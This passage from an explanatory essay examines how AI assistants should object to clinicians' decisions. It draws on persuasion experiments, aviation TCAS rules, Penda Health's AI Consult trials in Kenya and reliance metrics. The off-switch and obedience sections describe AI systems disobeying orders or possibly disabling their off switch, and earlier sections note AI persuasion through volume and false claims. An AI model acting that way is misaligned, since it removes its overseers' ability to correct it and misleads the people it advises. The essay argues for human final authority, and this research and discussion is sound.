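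The AI's advantage seems to have come from saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to replies of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

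The participants were members of the public who discussed policy for a median of 14 minutes with an AI told to persuade them. A doctor reading a two-line objection has more relevant knowledge and less to read. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points at a follow-up five to ten months later. But a doctor acts on an objection within minutes, so the immediate effect is the relevant one.

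The experiments did not compare how well AI argues for right and wrong answers to the same question, so they can't show whether its persuasiveness would mislead doctors more than it helped them. They do give a reason to limit the length of objections. If the assistant follows its best reason with ten weaker ones, the doctor may find the objection more convincing without having better grounds to accept it. She could also ask a second, independent system to argue for her original plan. Like Goldman's novice, she could then at least see which side has answered the other.

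### Rules for the last word

Even a good estimate of who is right does not settle who should decide. When the assistant objects, a hospital could let the doctor go ahead anyway, require her to acknowledge the objection first, send the dispute to a second person, or let the assistant overrule her.

The table applies several rules to the 1,000 prescriptions, again assuming that errors are independent and that each question has a right answer. When the doctor and the assistant agree, their answer stands.

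| Who settles a disagreement | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Doctor, who ignores every objection | 700 |
| Doctor, who yields to half of objections, right or wrong | 800 |
| Second doctor, right 70% of the time | 868 |
| Assistant | 900 |
| Doctor, who yields to 90% of right objections and 10% of wrong ones | 936 |
| Specialist, right 95% of the time | 953 |

Giving the doctor the last word can be the worst of these rules or nearly the best, depending on how well she can tell right objections from wrong ones. It is worse than letting the assistant prevail if she can't tell them apart, and better if she usually can.

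Requiring an acknowledgement ensures that she has seen the objection, which helps when messages are easy to miss, but it doesn't make her consider the objection. The captain of Flight 90 acknowledged his first officer's doubt by contradicting it. A better acknowledgement would require information that she can supply only by checking. For the ibuprofen, the assistant could ask for the date of the last kidney test instead of a click on "I understand".

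The assistant is right in 79% of disputed cases, so a second person improves on it only by being right more often than that. The second doctor in the table is not, and disputed cases are probably harder than average. So a hospital that wants a second opinion on a drug interaction should ask a pharmacist rather than whichever doctor is free. The pharmacist should see the case before learning who proposed what, since otherwise the second opinion may only repeat the assistant's. This takes time and staff, so it suits disputes where a mistake would be serious and the decision can wait.

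### When the machine prevails

In one well-known case from aviation, a machine's command takes priority over a person's instruction. Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, or TCAS. When two equipped aircraft come dangerously close, their systems coordinate by radio so that one crew hears a command to climb and the other a command to descend.

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision avoidance system (TCAS) commanded a climb, and the Boeing's commanded a descent. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the command to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller,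 who did not know what the systems had commanded, then repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev crew received opposite instructions from TCAS and the controller, and had no clear rule for choosing between them. Germany's accident investigators concluded in 2004 that the international rules on TCAS had been incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, has since made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

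Giving the machine priority works here for reasons besides its accuracy. The crew has only seconds to act, so nobody can consult a colleague. Everyone has the same aim, to avoid a collision. The two aircraft's systems also coordinate their instructions, so a pilot who descends because it seems sensible may fly into an aircraft whose pilot is following the system. The pilots still fly the aircraft and can refuse an instruction in an emergency.

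None of these conditions holds for the ibuprofen. The doctor has time to ask a question or order a blood test, the patient's aims are part of the decision, and no second machine's instructions depend on the doctor obeying. The Überlingen collision supports giving a machine the last word in a few narrow emergencies defined in advance. It also shows the danger of leaving it unclear who has the last word. If a hospital lets an assistant block a tenfold overdose, it should tell every doctor beforehand.

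### Models of when a machine should defer

The opposite problem is how to build a machine that accepts being overruled even when it has reason to think it is right. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching off has a payoff of 0.

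Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4, or 2 on average. If the human always knows which is true, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human will switch the robot off whenever the action would do harm. The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm the human.

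The robot gains less by waiting if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly 20% of the time, waiting is worth 4 (4.8 − 0.8), which is still better than the 2 from acting at once. At 40%, waiting is also worth 2, so the robot gains nothing by it. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, it would wait only for a human who chose wrongly less than 5% of the time. In this simple version, the robot defers only to someone who errs less often than it would by following its own best guess.

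Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a more realistic human, who errs mainly when little is at stake, and find a similar trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's errors. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

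This is a weak basis for deference by an assistant that knows more than its principal. The assistant may have good reason to think that the doctor is wrong about drug interactions more often than it is, and in the game it would then have no reason to wait for the doctor. It has a much better reason to wait when the question is what the patient wants, because the doctor is likely to know more about that. Designers could make the assistant less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that adding more uncertainty than the evidence warrants makes the robot less useful. They also assume that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants, and they acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

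*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes a series of orders from a human who knows what she wants but sometimes gives an order that does not serve it. The robot infers her preferences from her past orders and chooses the action that best satisfies them, which may not be the one she ordered. If its model of her is accurate, it serves her better than a robot that always obeys. As it learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

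The advantage can disappear if the model is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose model left out some of what the human cared about. These robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had followed orders. Robots whose model included irrelevant considerations were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

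The ibuprofen prescription shows how an assistant can go wrong by missing a consideration. If it weighs pain, kidney damage and cost but not the wedding on Saturday, it will judge the order to be an error. The more such orders it receives, the more careless the doctor will appear. Milli and colleagues suggest a partial check. Their robot obeys for an initial period and counts how often its model would have led it to disobey a first order. If that happens often, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

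Neither model lets the robot explain its disagreement, which is the option that matters most for an assistant. The off-switch robot can only propose an action and wait, and the robot that receives orders can only obey or disobey. An assistant that asks why the doctor chose ibuprofen may learn about the wedding from a one-sentence answer, without inferring it from hundreds of prescriptions.

### What developers and the law require

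Two large developers have told their assistants to object and then comply. According to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, one habit of a good professional is to point out when a course of action seems mistaken while respecting the principal's final decision. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is unwise, Claude may voice its concern but should try to fix the bug as asked. It may refuse to take part in something seriously wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to get its way.

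OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives similar guidance. When a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, the assistant should say so briefly and respectfully. Once the user understands the concern, the assistant should respect their decision. Understanding requires more than acknowledging the concern, although the assistant may have trouble telling whether someone has understood or is just impatient to continue.

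These rules protect the principal's right to overrule the assistant, but they do less for a principal who never exercises that right. An assistant could follow both documents exactly while working for a doctor who accepts all its objections, and its mistakes would still reach her patients. Anthropic's constitution also forbids manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. That would rule out a frightening exaggeration, but probably not a long and sincere list of reasons like those that were so persuasive in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

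Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the article generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

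These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists itself, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The requirement to be aware of automation bias is modest, since flawed recommendations misled the physicians in Pakistan even after they had been trained on AI. The requirement for two separate checks is stronger because it changes what people do as well as what they know. But a second check adds little if both reviewers see the machine's answer first.

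### Skill, rights and blame

There is a strong case for leaving the last word with the principal even when the assistant is more skilled, because knowing more about how to achieve something does not give anyone the right to choose what to achieve. A surgeon knows far more about an operation than the patient does, but may not perform it on a competent adult who refuses. The surgeon may say that refusing is a medical mistake, and may be right, but the decision is still the patient's because it is the patient's body and life.

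The doctor's right to decide is weaker than the patient's, since she holds it for the patient's benefit and under the hospital's rules. She can't defend a dangerous prescription by saying that she is in charge. But she can examine the patient, explain her reasons and answer for the result. Patients can complain about her, and a regulator can suspend her licence. The assistant has no comparable way to answer for its decisions. If greater skill did give someone the right to decide, authority would also have to shift whenever a developer released a better model, and sometimes from one question to the next.

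This argument does not rule out giving a machine priority. The aviation authorities had the right to make rules for pilots, and they used it to put TCAS commands above a controller's instructions. The system's accuracy was a good reason to make that rule, but its priority came from the rule. A hospital could likewise decide that its assistant may block certain overdoses, and withdraw that permission if the assistant performed badly.

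The main counterargument is that having the last word may be of little use to a person who cannot judge the advice. Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer, writes for the Modern War Institute that commanders formally keep the power to decide when the army uses autonomous systems. But he thinks the person working with an AI rarely has enough expertise to audit its output, and faster combat leaves less time to try. A commander may reject analysis that would have prevented casualties, or accept analysis that turns out to be wrong.

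A doctor may face the same problem. The record will show that she was warned by the assistant if she overrules a correct objection, and that she approved the change if she accepts a wrong one. Accepting every objection may be safest for her career, since a colleague is less likely to blame her for following a system that is right 90% of the time. The hospital could then hold her responsible for decisions that the assistant had in effect made. Making her more accountable would not give her the knowledge to decide better, and assigned accountability made no significant difference in the experiment with pilots.

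The doctor should still have the last word. She is the person most likely to know that the patient has stopped a drug or has an unusual reason for wanting it, and she can use that knowledge only if she can reject the assistant's objection. Her authority is real to the extent that she has the time and information to question an objection, and can reject it without being punished when her reasons were sound. Where these conditions are missing, responsibility should move to the people who arranged her work.

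A Swiss court took this view in 2007 when it convicted four managers at the controller's company of negligent homicide over the Überlingen collision. The controller had been alone on duty, covering two workstations, while maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and part of his conflict-warning system. Similarly, if a hospital gives a doctor two seconds to consider each objection and disciplines her whenever she rejects one, its managers have largely made the decision for her and should answer for the results.

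## AI objections in Kenyan clinics: a field test

Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an AI assistant called AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant can object to clinicians' decisions but leaves the final choice to them. Two large studies have compared clinicians who could see its objections with colleagues who could not, during routine patient care.

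Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship and then see patients on their own. They may treat an infant, a pregnant woman and a man with chest pain in the same shift, often without a specialist to ask. GPT-4o may well have more medical knowledge than they do about many of these cases, but neither study tested the model alone to measure the gap.

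### How the alerts work

AI Consult checks an officer's notes as she writes them and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels, modelled on a traffic light. A green tick means the assistant found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. Red marks a serious concern and brings up a message that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then change her plan or keep it.

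Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one yellow alert. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, was seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, and thought he had a cold. She got an alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri could check the boy's heart herself in a moment, so she did not have to rely on the assistant's judgment.

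Penda tried several ways of timing the alerts. An earlier version ran when officers clicked a button, which they did in only about 60% of visits. The team then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The final version runs whenever the officer finishes one part of the notes, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another. Testing also exposed a fault in which closing a red alert triggered a check of unfinished notes, which could produce another.

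Penda set the thresholds by giving the model examples of problems that warranted each colour. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert, because an officer needs them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. At first, many gaps in the patient's history also triggered one. Those objections were not unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the officers' work too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold to avoid alert fatigue. It added the green tick because officers had been waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

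### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits between January 30 and April 18, 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to see the alerts. For the other half, AI Consult ran in "shadow mode", checking their notes and logging its alerts without displaying them, so Penda could see which alerts these clinicians would have received and how many of the problems they fixed without a warning.

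Physicians graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each officer belonged to. After an introductory month, officers with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the assistant and still found them in about 49% of visits with it.

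The graders saw only the notes, so an officer who wrote more could look like a better clinician. Officers with the assistant did write longer notes, and history-taking errors fell the most, by 32%. But these officers also prescribed the wrong medicines less often, which longer notes alone would not explain. Two physicians grading the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. For treatment, their agreement scored 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI funded the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis.

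Patients did not clearly benefit. When Penda called them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose officers had the assistant said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 40% of patients answered.

Officers with the assistant also seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits in which the first check of any part of the notes came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while the share for the other officers, whose checks were hidden, stayed at 45% to 50%. Korom and colleagues think the officers had learned to avoid common mistakes. They may also have learned to write notes that the model rated well. Physicians who graded the notes found 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the assistant, while two OpenAI models found 19% and 22% fewer. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have found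 a larger effect because a language model had been checking those officers' notes all along.

### Alerts left in red

To see whether officers were acting on the alerts, Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the notes was still red at its last check. If an officer fixes the problem, the assistant checks again and usually returns yellow or green. The rate doesn't distinguish alerts that officers never saw from alerts that they read and rejected.

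At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so officers who could see the warnings were leaving about as many problems in place as those who could not. Penda reviewed the red alerts, found them generally good and concluded that officers were ignoring useful advice.

Some officers had not had a fair chance to use the tool. The system was slow, so alerts could arrive after the officer had moved on. Some officers also wrote their notes late, after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda sped up the software until the average response took under three seconds, and coached officers to write notes during the visit. A respected colleague at each clinic promoted the tool. Penda also told each officer her left-in-red rate and which tenth of her peers she fell in.

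The rate then fell to 20% among officers with the assistant and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 13% afterwards. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes Penda's efforts to win officers over as crucial for uptake. Those efforts probably helped, but Penda repaired the software at around the same time, so the study cannot separate the effect of coaching from that of faster, more visible alerts.

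Acting on the alerts also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the assistant and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits with many checks.

The table shows how often physicians found an error in notes that ended in each colour. It includes the hidden checks.

| Final colour | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

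The colours were informative, since errors were about twice as common after a final red as after a final green. But physicians found no meaningful error in about a third of the treatment plans left in red, so some officers may have been right to stand by them. The physicians also found errors in a third of the plans that ended in green, which an officer who took the green tick as approval would have missed.

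### Two deaths

Penda's staff filed twelve safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose officers had the assistant and five about other patients. Each group included one death.

A young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after seeing an officer while AI Consult was in shadow mode, which kept its alerts off the screen. The tool had raised several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the officer could not have ignored them because they were never shown.

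The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose officer did have access to the assistant. It raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. But this happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not reliably appear and Penda was not yet recording whether officers acknowledged them. Korom and colleagues say in their results that it is unclear whether the officer saw the warnings. They are less careful in their discussion, where they describe both deaths as potentially preventable with correct use of the tool and add that officers ignored critical alerts in some cases.

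So neither death is known to be a case of someone reading a correct warning and rejecting it. The infant's death may show only that a person must receive an objection before she can weigh it.

In three other reports, the assistant gave no useful warning about errors, one of which involved a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Korom and colleagues found no report of its advice creating a new danger. Twelve reports from nearly 40,000 visits are too few to rule out such cases, especially since staff may not notice harm from plausible advice.

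### A trial that measured patients' outcomes

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of whether AI Consult benefits patients. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the research.

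The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a bad prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval is compatible with a large benefit or a small harm.

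There were slightly more failures in the AI group than in the control group, but the adjusted results favored the AI group. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The most likely cause is that the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics where the AI group had most of its patients, the AI group would look worse overall even if the assistant helped at every clinic.

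Some invented numbers show how this can happen.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 failures in 800 (3%) | 8 failures in 200 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 failure in 200 (0.5%) | 8 failures in 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 25 failures in 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 failures in 1,000 (1.6%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients went to the clinic where failure was more common. Adjusting for clinic in effect compares patients within the same clinic. Differences between officers could skew the overall result in a similar way, and the trial's model adjusted for those too.

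In the real trial, the estimates favoured the assistant at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Michigan Public reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures" and adds that it was not statistically significant, but readers could miss that the number of failures did not fall. The trial does not establish whether the assistant prevents treatment failures.

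Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Most primary-care patients recover whatever the officer does, so even a useful assistant would be unlikely to produce such a large change. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Officers with the assistant wrote better notes. Among 2,000 visits that a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed, their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan were each about 70% higher. But the trial found no clear improvement in how officers prescribed antibiotics for fever or treated high blood pressure.

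Three features of the trial may have hidden some benefit. Penda already audited its officers' work, which left less room for improvement. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases. The trial also began four days after the 2025 study ended, so officers who had learned from the assistant may have taken better habits into the control group. On the other hand, the results could overstate the benefit elsewhere. The researchers caution in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that the findings still need testing in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

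### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and what the officers did about them. It rated 494 alerts as definitely safe and appropriate and another 424 as mostly so, for a total of 91.8%. It rated 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of their responses unjustified. According to the paper's flow diagram, the panel accepted 180 of the 195 decisions to follow an alert fully, but only 86 of the 573 decisions to follow one partly and 18 of the 232 decisions not to follow one. Officers had followed the assistant completely in only 15 of the 716 responses the panel judged unjustified.

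Partial responses made up most of the rest. An officer might add a missing test but keep an antibiotic that the patient didn't need. Counting that as an accepted alert would hide that she kept the antibiotic.

The next table separates the safe alerts from the unsafe ones.

| Panel's rating of the alert | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe (918) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
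| Somewhat or clearly unsafe (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Officers had some ability to tell safe alerts from unsafe ones, since they rejected 40% of the unsafe alerts outright and only 22% of the safe ones. They rarely followed alerts fully, and did so at almost the same rate for both kinds, which on its own would look like rubber-stamping. With only 42 unsafe alerts, it is uncertain how well they could tell the two apart.

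The 16 partial responses to unsafe advice are harder to interpret. An officer may have correctly followed the harmless part and ignored the dangerous part, or she may have done the reverse. The diagram does not show which happened, because it combines safe and unsafe alerts before giving the panel's verdict on the officers.

The panel may also have judged the officers too harshly. Its members read the alert as well as the notes, so the assistant's reasoning could have influenced them. They also could not see anything the officer had not written down. In the 2025 study, officers complained that the assistant recommended treatments that were not available locally, and an officer who ignored such advice might never have recorded why.

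Even so, the officers behaved very differently from the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions. The panel usually judged the assistant to be right, and officers usually did less than it advised, so underreliance was the more common problem here. Because the trial offered no additional incentives to use the tool, it may be a fair guide to what happens when a hospital installs an assistant and does nothing more to encourage its use.

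Overreliance persisted, however, and may have been worse with an earlier version. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of them, but the assistant gave actively harmful advice in 115 cases, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. The same staff can therefore ignore much of an assistant's good advice and still let harmful advice through. Some of the harmful recommendations may have matched what the officer already planned, in which case the assistant endorsed a mistake rather than causing it. For comparison, officers fully removed a risk from their original notes in 118 cases.

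Penda's own team had found no unsafe advice when it audited 100 cases from that version. If the larger review's rate of 7.8% were correct, the audit would almost certainly have found several examples. The two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards or looked at different periods in the tool's development. A hospital that wants to know how often its assistant gives harmful advice should therefore not rely only on the people who built it.

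### Rewarding officers for clearing alerts

Penda responded to underuse by pushing officers to leave fewer alerts in red. This was reasonable in the short term if most red alerts were as good as those in the trial. The panel found about 22 safe alerts for every unsafe one. An officer who followed them all would do more good than one who ignored them all, unless the average unsafe alert did more than 22 times as much harm as the average safe one did good.

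But the left-in-red rate measures obedience, and it rewards officers who stop judging the alerts. Suppose two officers each see 100 patients and get one red alert per visit, and 95 of each officer's 100 alerts are right. One officer changes her plan every time. The other acts on 94 of the right alerts and rejects the five wrong ones. The second officer judges the alerts much better, but Penda's ranking would put her lower because she leaves six visits in red and the first officer leaves none.

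An officer can sometimes clear a wrong alert honestly by adding the fact that the assistant lacked. But one officer in the 2025 study complained that the assistant kept flagging injections in red even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. If that officer was right, the easiest way to improve the score would have been to prescribe tablets anyway.

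By the end of the study, the 10% of officers with the lowest rates left no visits in red, compared with up to 20% of visits at the start. They may have become very good at fixing real problems, or they may have stopped rejecting alerts. Their rate would be zero either way. The officers who left the most alerts in red got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had disengaged. The ranking therefore seems to have had the least effect on the officers who most needed to pay attention.

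In the later trial, officers rejected 17 of the 42 unsafe alerts. Officers have the last word so that they can reject such alerts, but a ranking by left-in-red rate would have counted all 17 refusals against them. Penda could keep the coaching and remove that penalty by having physicians review a sample of each officer's unresolved alerts and counting only those the officer should have followed.

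## Checking whether objections are weighed or rubber-stamped

A hospital can't tell from acceptance rates alone whether its doctors weigh an assistant's objections. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 objections, of which 80 are right, and each accepts 80. The first accepts all the right ones. The second accepts 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones, about what she would get by choosing at random. Penda's left-in-red rate has the same weakness.

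### Two rates instead of one

To tell these doctors apart, the hospital needs to know what each would have done without the assistant, whether the assistant was right, and what she finally did. A framework by Schemmer and colleagues uses these facts to calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the person switched to the AI's answer when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often the person kept their initial answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

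| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first | Both right | RSR: how often the person keeps the right answer |
| Person wrong at first | RAIR: how often the person switches to the right answer | Both wrong |

The rates ignore cases where both were right or both were wrong, because choosing between the two answers would not change the result.

The best score is 100% on both. A doctor who always defers has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who never listens has the reverse. A doctor who rubber-stamps accepts right and wrong objections at the same rate, so her RAIR and RSR add to 100%. The further the sum rises above 100%, the better a doctor is at telling right objections from wrong ones. The first doctor in the example scores 100% on both, and the second scores 80% and 20%.

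When an assistant objects to an instruction, the instruction is the doctor's first answer. In the rule for objecting, a is the chance that she yields to a right objection, and b is the chance that she yields to a wrong one. RAIR estimates a, and 1 − RSR estimates b. A hospital that measured both could use them to set the assistant's threshold for objecting instead of guessing.

### Forty-six physicians and an assistant that cites sources

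*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in dermatology. The study's assistant, CORA, searches medical guidelines and a textbook, then answers with citations. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, an older model that a clinic can host on its own computers. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

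Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows the two starting points and what the physicians did. The figures of 473 and 44 come from subtraction.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48, of which the physician kept the right answer in 31 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171, of which the physician switched to the right answer in 110 | 44 |

RAIR was therefore 64.3% (110 of 171) and RSR 64.6% (31 of 48). The two add up to about 129%, so the physicians were not rubber-stamping. They took CORA's advice in 64% of the cases where it would have corrected them, and gave up their own answer in 35% of the cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. With these rates and the costs used earlier, the threshold for objecting would be about 11%.

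The next table compares the physicians with two simple alternatives. The last two rows are calculated from the study's counts rather than observed by Chanda and colleagues.

| How the final answer is chosen | Right out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physician after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| Always CORA's answer | 644 | 87.5% |
| The right answer whenever either had it | 692 | 94.0% |

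On average, the physicians would have done better by always deferring to CORA than by using their own judgement. They would have done better still if they had judged perfectly when to defer.

The physicians fell 84 answers short of that ideal. In 61 cases they did not adopt a right answer from CORA, and in 17 they gave up their own right answer when CORA was wrong. In the other six, they and CORA had both been right, but they changed to a wrong answer, perhaps by mistake. They thus missed more than three times as many right answers through underreliance as through overreliance. If they had resisted all of CORA's wrong advice and changed nothing else, they would have reached 625 right answers, fewer than the 644 they would have reached by always deferring.

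This is not a good argument for telling doctors to defer. Every question had one right answer and came with all the facts, so the physicians had no private knowledge to contribute. Chanda and colleagues also drew the questions from those for which CORA rated its evidence as sufficient. These made up less than half of a larger set, and CORA would probably do worse on the rest.

The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement might have come from a second look. This effect seems to have been small, since all 110 corrections came in cases where CORA was right, and nobody corrected the 44 answers where both the physician and CORA had been wrong. But a wrong suggestion from CORA may also have kept some physicians from finding the right answer.

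### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The physicians' responses depended heavily on what they thought of the citations.

| Physician's view of the cited passages | Switched to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

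When a citation seemed to support CORA, the physicians followed 77% of its right advice and 65% of its wrong advice, which is close to rubber-stamping. When no citation seemed to support it, they rejected nearly all the wrong advice but also two-thirds of the right advice.

The physicians had reason to give weight to a cited passage that supported CORA's answer. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who rated them found such a passage, and on 65.8% of the others. But a supporting passage misled the physicians when CORA was wrong. Chanda and colleagues point out that a source can cover the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. In the ibuprofen case, the assistant might cite a genuine and relevant guideline warning against ibuprofen with ramipril and a diuretic, but the guideline could not show that the patient still takes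 the diuretic.

The fall from 92% to 34.8% does not prove that citations caused the physicians to give in. They rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated the passages more generously. Some wrong answers may also have been more plausible than others, with or without a citation. The comparison involves only 48 decisions. An experiment could test whether citations have this effect by randomly attaching supporting, merely relevant or no citations to the same right and wrong answers.

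### An audit in four steps

A hospital could calculate the same two rates for its own assistant. It would have to record the doctor's first answer, find out whether her answer or the assistant's was right, check how long she spent on the objection, and add some objections it knows are wrong.

The hospital has to record the doctor's first answer before the assistant responds. An instruction to prescribe ibuprofen counts as a first answer if the doctor thought about it before giving it. She may have entered only a rough order, so the hospital could ask for a considered answer in a sample of cases. Asking doctors to commit first may itself improve their judgement, as it did for Yan's trainee teachers, so those cases could look better than ordinary ones.

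Next, reviewers judge a sample of objections without knowing whether the doctor accepted them. They should see the patient's facts and the two proposed treatments, but not who proposed which. The sample must include both accepted and rejected objections, and the hospital must then weight the two groups by how common each is.

Suppose doctors accepted 1,600 objections and rejected 400, and reviewers examined 200 of each. They found that 180 of the accepted objections and 120 of the rejected ones were right. Scaled up to all 2,000 objections, this means doctors accepted 1,440 right objections and 160 wrong ones, and rejected 240 right ones and 160 wrong ones. RAIR is 1,440 out of 1,680, or 86%, and RSR is 160 out of 320, or 50%. Without the weighting, the hospital would calculate a RAIR of 60% and an RSR of 80%, and would worry about underreliance when doctors were accepting half of the wrong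 objections.

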